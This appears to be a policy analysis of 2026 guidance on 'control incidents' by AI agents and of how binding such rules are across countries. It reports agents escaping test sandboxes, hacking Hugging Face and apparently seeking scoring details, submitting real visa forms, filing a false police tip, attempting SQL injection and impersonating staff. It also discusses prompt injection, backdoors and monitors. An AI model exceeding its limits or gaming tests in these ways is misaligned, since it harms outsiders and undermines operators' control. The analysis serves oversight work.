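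The change of audience is probably more important. The joint guidelines of 2023 also addressed developers, but as suppliers who should build a secure product for their customers. The October guidance addresses them as organisations whose own test environments can endanger outsiders before a product exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had made a similar shift four days earlier. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI wants to work with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, on practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements.

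Tests are risky partly because a company that wants to know how much damage its model could do in a criminal's hands has to switch off some of the safeguards that normally make the model refuse. It then runs its newest model in this state, often on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the October guidance focuses especially on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

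### What happened in 2026

The best-known incident took place in July at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

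*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the other companies whose models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported the Google case and NPR the Meta case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Information Age covered the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

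| Incident | Who was affected, and how much | When they or the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own research systems | Public within weeks |
| An Anthropic model and US visa forms, May and August | The State Department received 20 incomplete applications and processed none | Public in October, up to five months later |
| An Anthropic model and the Philadelphia police, July | The police received one false homicide tip | Early October, two to three months later |
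| Google's Gemini, summer | Three companies | Public by mid-October |
| A Meta model, summer | One outside firm | Public by 8 August |
| An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal, June | The Australian government; the prime minister called the direct effects minor | September, about three months later |

AISI has reported 19 instances of agents misbehaving across 10 evaluation runs. These figures don't show how often agents misbehave unless one also knows how many runs were without incidents.

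Nobody has a full count of these incidents. Johnson reports that many of the AI companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's incident became known, developers quickly found others that had gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

Official reporting systems revealed little about these incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, finds that the public learned of them only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Even the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. The known cases are therefore a poor sample. They come from companies that looked for incidents and chose to publish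 them, or from victims who noticed something.

### What counts as a control incident

The central term in the October guidance is "control incident", which NIST, NSA and CISA define as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have set those limits to define the scope of the task or to keep people in control. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect an outsider.

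The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cyber security incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. The same event can be both, as at Hugging Face, where agents exceeded their limits and broke into somebody else's computers. A control incident may also involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical equipment, contacts outsiders or makes a payment without authorisation.

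Hoefer classes the visa applications as a control incident rather than a conventional intrusion. Anthropic had asked its model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Nobody had hacked the model, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. The boundary is less sharp than this example suggests, because the US legal definition of a cyber security incident also includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. The State Department could reasonably object that twenty bogus applications violate such a policy.

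A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's password outside its task, and the test happens to end before the agent uses it. No incident has occurred, but the company has learned that an agent can get to its passwords. Near-misses are probably far more common than incidents, so they give a company more to learn from, with much less harm.

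The definition is practical because investigators only need to know what the operator allowed and what the agent did. They don't have to establish the agent's motives or whether it "knew" that it was outside its test environment, which experts could argue about for years.

The word "significant" is harder to apply. NIST, NSA and CISA tell each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, one company may report a trivial event that another leaves out, and a company that reports more incidents than another may simply be more honest.

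### Three difficult cases

The agencies say in a footnote that they regard actions resulting from an adversarial prompt injection as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model with an intentional backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted in advance. Under this rule, it is a cyber security incident when the office assistant in the earlier example reads an email with a hidden instruction and forwards the firm's contracts to an outsider, even though the assistant exceeded its limits and the worker never asked for this.

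Incidents caused by prompt injection need different remedies from those in which the agent acted unprompted. After an injection, the firm has to find the attacker and limit what outside text can make the agent do. If the agent acted unprompted, there is no attacker to find, and the same thing may happen again without any malicious input.

At first, the firm often can't tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions on its own or followed instructions hidden by an attacker. The security team may see the agent sending contracts outside the firm but need days to find the hidden line in one of 4,000 emails. The firm should therefore stop the agent and save the evidence in either case, and classify the incident later. Some incidents will involve both causes. If a hidden instruction tells an agent to copy one file and the agent then breaks into a second system that the attacker never mentioned,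 the injection explains only the copying.

The definition's wording also leaves a gap when an instruction comes from an honest outsider. Suppose a supplier writes "please send me all the contracts you have on file", meaning only his own, and the assistant sends him everybody's. The supplier is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the definition, read literally, makes this action uninstructed, and a significant leak would be a control incident. That is defensible, since the fault lies in what the assistant accepted as an instruction, but it means that how an identical leak is classified depends on the sender's intentions. Messages between agents raise the same issue. If one agent persuades another to leave its test environment, neither is the operator, and it would be odd to call either an outside attacker. The phrase "one or more SI agents" suggests that investigators should treat such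 a group as a single source.

A harder case is an agent that reads a vague instruction too broadly. In October the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They attempted an SQL injection and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice.

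Trajectory's request for persistence does little to excuse the impersonation under the definition, which depends on whether the operator directed the agent to take the particular action. Nobody had directed these agents to pose as Epoch employees. Because the definition includes the word "implicit", Trajectory didn't need to have written down a ban on impersonation, since any sensible reader of the task would have assumed one. The attempts on the live site count even though, as Neely says, nobody came to harm.

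This reasoning needs a limit, or every misunderstanding would become an incident. When the gym assistant from the previous section removed a stranger from a waiting list, it broke an implicit rule, but few people would want that reported to the NSA. Whether such a case counts depends on whether it is "significant", and there is no scale for judging that. A useful test might be whether a new employee with the same instructions would have known to ask first, and whether somebody would have had to repair the result. The agencies offer no such test, but they reduce the number of doubtful cases by telling operators to state the scope and limits of the task clearly in an agent's instructions.

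The remaining case is an agent that breaks out to finish the task it was given. The visa model was trying to submit a form, as Anthropic had asked. At Hugging Face, if METR is right, the agents were looking for information about how to do well in their test. Both incidents meet the definition, even if they could be described as excessive diligence rather than disobedience, because the agents chose a method the operator had not assigned and crossed a boundary the operator had set.

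An event can still be a control incident if mistakes by the company's own engineers contributed to it. The agencies say that a control incident may involve an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". This matters because faulty set-up seems to be a common explanation, and the NPR report on the Meta case linked that case to a sandbox error. A faulty set-up may reduce the agent's share of the blame, but the company still has to explain why the agent exploited it.

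The hardest incidents to classify are those in which an agent attacks the wrong target in good faith. Suppose a company tells its agent to break into a practice server, but a configuration error sends the agent's traffic to a real company with a similar name. The agent followed its instructions as it understood them, but the operator did not direct it at the real company, so the attack was strictly uninstructed. It would be more natural to call this the operator's accident, and a report that groups it with the Hugging Face case would mislead anyone looking for patterns in how models behave. Root-cause analysis can separate the two, as long as the company publishes the cause of each incident along with the total number.

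### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA arrange the practices in five stages, which follow the order of existing NIST advice on cyber incidents.

| Stage | Practices | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Keep agents within limits and decide beforehand who does what |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Notice a breach, and make sure the alarm itself works |
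| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Stop the activity without losing the record of it |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment | Avoid a repeat when the agent runs again |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties; 9. Notice to government; 10. Publication | Let others protect themselves and learn |

Much of the preparation also appears in *Careful adoption*: minimal access, a short list of permitted network destinations and a way to stop an agent quickly. In advice more specific to AI laboratories, the agencies want companies to use disposable computing infrastructure where possible and to restrict communication between agents so that they can't coordinate without permission. They also tell companies to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An ordinary IT department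 can leave a minor misconfiguration in place for months because attackers may never find it. A laboratory that tests hacking agents can't count on this, because the agents inside its own network are good at finding such flaws.

Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying solely on other AI systems to watch the agents, a practice that METR's president told Congress had become almost universal among frontier companies. The sentence Johnson quotes is narrower. It calls for people as well as AI systems to test the controls before use, and for companies to use AI for such tests only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. Still, the caution fits the practice of validating monitors, because an untested monitor can fail to raise an alert when an agent misbehaves.

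#### Stopping and restarting

The agencies want each company to have a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces those responses automatically. According to Johnson, companies should also have shutdown policies for when to take a model or test offline. Executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff brief them on the relevant risks.

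Automatic enforcement suits stopping an agent, and executive involvement suits deciding whether to restart it. A program can stop an agent in seconds, while an executive may be unavailable. A false alarm during a test usually wastes some computing time and causes a delay, which is less harmful than shutting down a company's ordering system, as in the earlier example. Automatic shutdown is therefore easier to justify in a laboratory than almost anywhere else. Restarting is seldom urgent, so a senior person has time to ask what went wrong. It also makes sense for someone outside the team running the test to make this decision, because the team has a deadline and wants its results.

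The seventh practice is for the company to verify and strengthen its containment before the agent resumes. Fixing only the hole the agent used is not enough if the agent found it by trying many. After the Trajectory incident, for example, blocking a single page on Epoch's website would have achieved little. The company needs to know why the agent was looking for a way out and whether the new limits would stop it if it looked again.

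#### Keeping the evidence

According to Hoefer's summary, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse the root cause and write a report afterwards.

Some of this conflicts with the advice on preparation. Disposable infrastructure is safer because anything an agent leaves behind is deleted when the test ends, but so is the evidence, unless the company copies it elsewhere first. How long the company keeps its logs also matters. Anthropic did not detect the false police tip of July until late September. A company that deleted its test logs after 30 days could not have reconstructed such a case, and might never have discovered it.

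#### Telling the government and the public

The ninth practice is notifying government, and the tenth is publication. Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for companies to share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has used stronger language, saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. The task force is interested in hacks and jailbreaks as well as control incidents, so a company could end up reporting one event through two channels under two definitions.

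Hoefer expects a body of incident reports to show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them, and to help insurers and courts as well as evaluators. The main obstacle he identifies is that a candid report records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a report that formally follows the practice but teaches readers nothing. GovAI has recommended covering near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. Such reports are easiest to encourage for near-misses, because nobody has suffered a loss to sue over.

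NIST, NSA and CISA also leave a gap by writing primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they add that the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting has to reach further, since hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026 and many of them operate in unconstrained environments. They also cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. The worm is better evidence about misuse than about control incidents, because somebody built it to spread. Reporting still has to reach further, because a small firm that runs a downloaded model has no incident team and no large developer sees its logs.

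### Victims and what the guidance offers them

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The document's emphasis supports him. The first seven practices concern the company's own preparation, detection, response and recovery, and only the eighth covers coordination with affected parties. The preparations do, however, include creating channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and supply information.

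The agencies can fairly answer that they set out to help the AI industry handle incidents and did not claim to write guidance for everyone. Preventing a breach also helps potential victims more than apologizing to them afterwards, however well. A company whose systems an agent has breached can follow the same established advice as after any other intrusion, such as NIST's guide to incident response.

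That advice covers only part of what victims need. Hugging Face could look for damage on its own servers, but only OpenAI could say what its agents had copied, whether all of them had stopped and whether any stolen credentials remained in their files. Victims of an ordinary intrusion don't expect the intruder to tell them what was taken. Here the responsible party is a known company with detailed records, so a victim could reasonably expect to receive the relevant logs quickly. "Coordinate" could include sharing those logs, or it could mean only a phone call.

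The Philadelphia police had even less information. Their systems showed no intrusion, only a tip that looked like other tips. An inbound reporting channel at Anthropic was useless to them unless they knew that an Anthropic model had written the tip. Such channels work only if outsiders can identify an agent's owner, something the NCSC recommended in August. NIST's plans don't clearly address this problem. NIST lists coordinating responsibilities among "model developers, deployers, and users" as future work, but a police department that receives a false tip is none of these.

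The Trajectory case had a better outcome for Epoch, the organisation affected. Epoch published its own account on the same day as Trajectory and proposed three minimum standards for evaluations: informed consent before testing, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Neely believes the certainty that the other would publish disciplined each organisation. He concedes that two reports are limited evidence for a theory, and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open. His explanation also depends on the victim knowing what happened, and Epoch, as a specialist in AI, was unusually well placed to find out.

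Consent before testing would be a bigger change than anything in the eighth practice, because it would give outsiders a say before the incident. It works when a company intends to test against somebody's website, but not for accidental targets, because a company can't ask permission of an organisation that its agent was never supposed to reach.

### Whether the practices would have changed the outcome

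The false homicide tip is a good case for this question because its timing is fairly clear. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained that it took roughly two months to detect and report.

Better notification rules would have helped very little, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. Even if Anthropic had called the police within an hour of finding the tip, the police would have heard at most about two weeks sooner. A duty to disclose "immediately" would not remove the earlier delay, because it can only start once the company knows.

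The earlier practices might have made a difference. If Anthropic had limited the model to a strict list of network destinations that excluded the police website, the tip would never have reached the police. The same limit would have stopped the visa applications. Some tests need access to the open web, and for those the company would have had to rely on monitoring. The guidance calls for monitoring, but a company can adopt it sincerely and still miss one web form among millions of actions.

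The Medicare breach is harder to judge. If OpenAI knew about it in June or July, it should have told the Australian government then, under the practice on affected parties, instead of in September. If OpenAI discovered the breach late, the case resembles the Philadelphia one. The practice on government notice would not necessarily have helped, because its channels go to three US agencies. The NSA could presumably have alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, its Five Eyes partner, but a voluntary report to US agencies does not replace telling the government whose portal the agent entered.

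In the Hugging Face incident, the recommended practices would have mattered most before the break-in. The agencies probably had this incident in mind when they advised restricting contact between agents and assuming that agents will find weaknesses, because the advice fits it so closely. OpenAI had controls, but its agents got past them. The same could happen to a company that has every item listed under "technical controls" but tests them badly.

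The aftermath might have looked much the same under the October guidance. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, METR investigated and OpenAI published an account, which covers much of the reporting stage. GovAI, however, considers the voluntary investigations of such incidents too limited in scope and says they left important questions unanswered. The guidance encourages partnerships with independent auditors, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI would still have decided how much the investigators could see.

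## How binding the guidance is

Companies are free to ignore the October practices, which NIST, NSA and CISA call "voluntary" in their opening sentence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* ends with a disclaimer that the material is general, isn't legal advice and shouldn't be relied on in a particular situation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept no liability for losses that result from relying on it. The NSA says only that organisations "are encouraged" to adopt the measures.

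The text of *Careful adoption* is much firmer. *Careful adoption* tells organisations to adopt an agent while "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", and calls human oversight and monitoring "essential prerequisites". Firm wording does not give these lines legal force, though a manager who read only them might think it does. Legal force depends on who issued a rule, under what power and to whom.

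Rules about agents can have five kinds of force.

| Kind of force | What it is | Example | If an organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A recommendation that anyone may decline | *Careful adoption* | Nothing happens for that reason alone |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Advice that a court, regulator or insurer uses to judge whether somebody was careful enough | A regulator's security guide, cited in a lawsuit | It may lose a case or pay a fine after something goes wrong |
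| Technical standard | An agreed specification that a law or contract can refer to | The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| Binding directive | An order that certain government bodies must by law obey | CISA's directive on security updates | The body breaks a legal duty and answers to its superiors |
| Statute | A law, including an EU regulation | The EU's AI Act | Authorities can order changes or impose fines |

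The same security measure can appear in both voluntary guidance and binding rules. Least privilege, for example, is advice in *Careful adoption*, part of several technical standards and a legal duty for some organisations. Anyone deciding whether they may ignore the guidance therefore also has to check whether a binding rule requires the same thing.

### US civilian agencies

CISA can issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), 44 U.S.C. §§ 3552 to 3554. The directives don't apply to national security systems, certain other military and intelligence systems, or private companies.

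CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive of 10 June, sets rules for patching rather than for AI agents. CISA justified it partly by warning that attackers who use AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on unpatched systems. For each flaw, an agency asks whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain partial or total control.

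If a flaw is at the dangerous end of all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in, according to Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt this timetable. The key actions in CISA's bulletin (2026) cover patching, exposed systems and network scans, and none of them mentions AI agents.

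The directive does cover the software that agents run on. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a flaw in Langflow, a package for building AI pipelines, that exposed thousands of installations. A US agency running a vulnerable copy on a public server would have to ask the same four questions about the flaw as about one in a web server.

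Suppliers can patch particular routes for a prompt injection attack but not the underlying weakness. Wiley Rein points out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws without a patch. A directive built around patches therefore can't do much about prompt injection.

Civilian agencies nevertheless have a binding duty to limit their AI agents' access. FISMA requires them to follow NIST's federal standards, which require controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. For systems of moderate or high impact, those controls include least privilege, which expressly covers "processes acting on behalf of users". That describes an AI agent well, although NIST wrote the control long before anyone used one.

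CISA could issue a directive specifically on agents. It chose to give advice instead in its latest publication on the subject, even though attackers' AI agents had already hit agencies that must follow its directives. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes the publication as guidance.

A practical reason for caution is that CISA would struggle to check whether an agent's access was "broad", whereas it can check whether an agency installed a patch within three days. An order to list every agent, with its owner and the accounts it can use, would be much easier to enforce and would make a sensible first directive.

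An order to agencies can also affect their suppliers. BOD 26-04 does not bind contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run systems for them. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that its new rules on vulnerabilities would become mandatory by the same December deadline. A future directive on AI agents would probably affect suppliers in the same way.

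### US national security systems

The NSA's director could once issue binding operational directives for the government's intelligence, military and classified systems, much as CISA does for civilian systems. The White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022), known as National Security Memorandum 8, expanded the director's authority as "National Manager" for these systems, a role that dates from 1990, to include this power.

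President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the power to make general rules belongs to the Committee on National Security Systems. Its four members are the NSA's director and representatives of the defence department, the intelligence community and the White House budget office. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it.

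The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), a summary of the memorandum, confirms that the committee's directives bind all owners and operators of national security systems. Trump gave the committee 90 days to decide which of the NSA's older directives to keep. The committee must move the requirements of those directives into its own, after which the NSA will withdraw the originals.

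The NSA's director can still issue emergency directives in response to a substantial threat, or to intelligence that an adversary has the ability and intent to attack these systems. He can then order the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" with a system, including one a contractor operates for the agency. For example, if the NSA learned that a foreign service could hijack an agent on classified networks, it could presumably order agencies to disconnect the agent at once. Making *Careful adoption* a permanent rule would be up to the committee.

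NIST's standards are also the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise. The October practices probably don't count as a standard, even though they carry NIST's name, because NIST and its partners issued them as voluntary.

The White House requires agencies to report incidents on national security systems that meet thresholds set by the committee. For example, an agency would have to report that an agent had exceeded its limits on a classified network if the event met a threshold. The October practices only recommend that an AI company report the same problem in its own laboratory.

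Binding US rules on AI in national security systems may come from another memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems. It also gave them 120 days, until early October, to prepare guidance that sets baseline AI security practices.

In the June memorandum, Trump also told defence and intelligence agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. *Careful adoption*, which the NSA had co-written a month earlier, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks. The two are partly compatible, because the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. But an official who can't satisfy both has to follow the president's order,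 since the guidance is only advice.

### The United Kingdom

The NCSC can warn a company about an agent and help after an attack, but it isn't a regulator, so it can't inspect the company, order it to restrict the agent or fine it. Those powers belong to the data protection regulator and sector regulators.

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the main security law for essential services, require operators of services such as hospitals, electricity and drinking water to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect their systems. Operators must also have regard to guidance from their regulator, which means considering it seriously and having a good reason to depart from it. The regulations create no such duty for NCSC advice, but if a regulator copied the NCSC's interim advice on agents into its own guidance, operators would have to take it into account.

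The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary too. It contains 13 principles for organisations that develop or run AI systems. Under one provision, an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and somebody should assess the risk of granting them. This provision resembles the agencies' demand on broad access and predates *Careful adoption* by more than a year.

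The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the 2018 regulations to more organisations, including data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The government introduced the bill in November 2025. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that ministers were still considering additions, including a ban on buying from risky vendors.

On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI cyber security incidents to help it find out how they happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers plan to consult industry and write the details into secondary legislation, so companies will have to wait to learn exactly what they must do, even if Parliament passes the bill quickly. Because the amendment is about incidents, it may not address how much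 access an agent should have.

### How the British code became a European standard

The British government took its code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) to have it made an international standard. ETSI is not an EU body, and its members include companies and governments from many countries, so the UK could work through it after leaving the EU. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025. After a vote by national standards bodies, ETSI published a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and covers an AI system from design to end of life.

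A company has to follow the European standard EN 304 223 only if a law or one of its contracts requires it. National standards bodies in ETSI's system, however, must adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

EU law gives a stronger effect to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. EN 304 223 is a European standard, but that alone does not give it this effect under the AI Act. The Commission asked two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for the Act.

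The ETSI standard can influence public bodies even though it has no legal force. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it as further reading, along with the voluntary British code it is based on. Ireland's NCSC-IE reviewed the standard when it prepared its own risk assessment, which advises the Irish public sector.

### Germany and the European Union

Several EU laws apply to agents, although legislators wrote none of them specifically with agents in mind.

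| Law | Who has duties | What is relevant to agents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, through national laws | Risk management, including access control, and incident reports | Germany's law took effect in December 2025; Ireland still has to pass its own |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Secure design, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
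| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout the system's life | Originally from 2 August 2026 for most such systems |

The date when Article 15 starts to apply has been in dispute. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules until December 2027 at the latest for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amended text of the Act gives the date that applies to each system.

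According to NCSC-IE's summary, Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour, which would include many prompt injection attacks. The article also requires robustness against errors and faults, which could cover an agent that causes harm without being attacked.

However, many agents fall outside Article 15, because the AI Act's list of high-risk systems is based mainly on what a system is for. The recruiter's agent that read a hidden line in a CV would be on the list, which includes software that filters job applications. An office assistant with access to every mailbox in a firm usually would not be, even though it might do more damage. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Crowell & Moring, is therefore misleading when it includes "high-autonomy agents" among the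 systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

The BSI has more formal power than the NCSC. Under the BSI Act it sets minimum standards that federal bodies must meet, and it supervises many companies under Germany's NIS2 law. Its guide to evasion attacks and its zero trust paper with ANSSI are not minimum standards, so ministries may choose other measures. They have less freedom to depart from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's general security catalogue, which already includes a rule that organisations should give users only the rights they need.

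### Ireland's baseline for public bodies

Irish public bodies should treat the NCSC-IE risk assessment as a "baseline", but its four main actions are recommendations: setting up governance before using AI, identifying what is at risk, including AI in existing security processes and planning countermeasures. The binding duties come from the AI Act, data protection law and, once Ireland passes its National Cyber Security Act, NIS2.

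The assessment describes agents as assets that need protection, because they often hold elevated credentials and can act on a large scale. NCSC-IE tells organisations that are actively exploring agents to make this risk a priority. It also recommends the CyFun framework, which is meant to help organisations meet their NIS2 duties, and expects certification to be available in Ireland in 2027. A public body that adopted CyFun now would be both following advice and preparing to comply with the law.

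The centre surveyed 77 people in public bodies, and 12 replied. Nine of the 12 said they had policies and some basic security controls for AI. Respondents wanted a checklist of "must have" controls and a list of approved tools, so at least some officials want something more definite than general advice. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this view is.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

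The Australian Signals Directorate also writes the Information Security Manual, a large catalogue of security controls. The manual is not law, but the government's Protective Security Policy Framework requires federal departments to apply it. Most private companies can choose whether to do so. The agency could therefore make parts of *Careful adoption* binding on government by adding controls for agents to the manual.

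Such controls would not have stopped an OpenAI agent from breaching the Medicare portal. The manual can require a department to secure its portal, but it does not bind a foreign company that tests an agent elsewhere. *Careful adoption* addresses developers such as OpenAI, but only as advice.

Existing Australian laws also fit the case badly. The Criminal Code's basic offence of unauthorised access applies only if a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which would be hard to prove if nobody told the agent to enter the portal. The Privacy Act requires the organisation that held the data to report serious breaches, but here that organisation was the victim, which learned of the breach late. Requiring AI companies to tell victims promptly would fill this gap better than stricter rules for departments.

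### Singapore and China

Singapore publishes *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, which NCSC-IE consulted. Like the Five Eyes documents, they are advice.

China's approach gives a regulator a larger role. According to Crowell & Moring, the Cyberspace Administration and two economic ministries issued a policy on agents on 8 May 2026, a week after *Careful adoption* came out. The policy sets common safety principles and also promotes rapid adoption, in line with a national target of 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030. The Cyberspace Administration enforces China's internet laws, so companies there have good reason to treat the principles as a sign of what it may enforce. The NCSC has nothing to enforce, so its guidance can't create the same expectation.

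### One demand, six organisations

An organisation that installs an office assistant able to read and send messages from every staff mailbox, because this is simpler than setting separate permissions, has ignored the demand never to give an agent broad access.

| Organisation | Closest binding rule | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agency | FISMA and NIST's least privilege control | Its inspector general may criticise it, and Congress and the White House may press for changes, but there is no fine |
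| US defence contractor | Security terms in its defence contracts | It may lose a contract, or face a fraud claim if it falsely certified that it complied |
| British hospital | The 2018 regulations and UK data protection law | Regulators can order changes or impose fines, most likely after a leak |
| German ministry | BSI minimum standards and IT-Grundschutz | The BSI can object and press for changes; a fine is unlikely |
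| Private bank in Frankfurt | The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Supervisors can order changes or impose penalties even if nothing has leaked |
| AI company in California | Few specific US rules; EU duties for the most capable models | Little may happen in the US until somebody suffers harm, but the European Commission can impose fines under the AI Act |

None of them breaks the law merely by ignoring *Careful adoption*, but at least five probably break another rule, because security law and contracts included least privilege long before AI agents existed.

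The bank is the most strictly regulated. EU law requires it to limit access to what is needed for "legitimate and approved functions", and its supervisors inspect it routinely. The hospital's duties are broader and vaguer, and a regulator may not look closely at its email assistant until patient records have leaked.

How binding the guidance is for the defence contractor depends on what its assistant does and where it runs. If the assistant runs on a national security system that the contractor operates for an agency, an NSA emergency directive could apply to it through that agency. If it runs on the contractor's own network and handles sensitive government information, the contract will normally require least privilege. Neither rule covers an assistant that only books rooms in an office without government work, and there the NSA only encourages the contractor to follow the guidance.

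The AI company is the hardest to bind, even though the guidance gives it the most to do. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the model and its infrastructure and report serious incidents. These duties cover theft of the model more clearly than they cover an assistant with too much access to the company's mail. In the US, even the October practices are only advice, although Johnson describes them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments.

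The binding rules in this example use general terms such as "necessary" and "appropriate". A firm could argue that its assistant needs access to every mailbox to find what the firm has promised a supplier. An inspector would then have to decide what "necessary" means for a program whose tasks nobody can list in advance. The agencies' guidance addresses this problem, so it may influence how authorities apply binding rules even where the guidance itself is not binding.

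### Guidance as a standard of care

A person suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and thereby caused a loss. Published guidance can help with the second point by showing that the defendant should have known about a danger and that a precaution was available.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if the cost of a precaution, *B*, is lower than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

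*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose it would cost a firm $5,000 to restrict the office assistant to its user's own mailbox, and broad access creates a 2% chance of a $1 million leak. The expected loss is $20,000, so the firm should have spent the $5,000. Courts rarely have such exact figures. But once six national agencies have warned about email assistants that can write to any inbox, a firm can hardly claim it had no reason to expect trouble.

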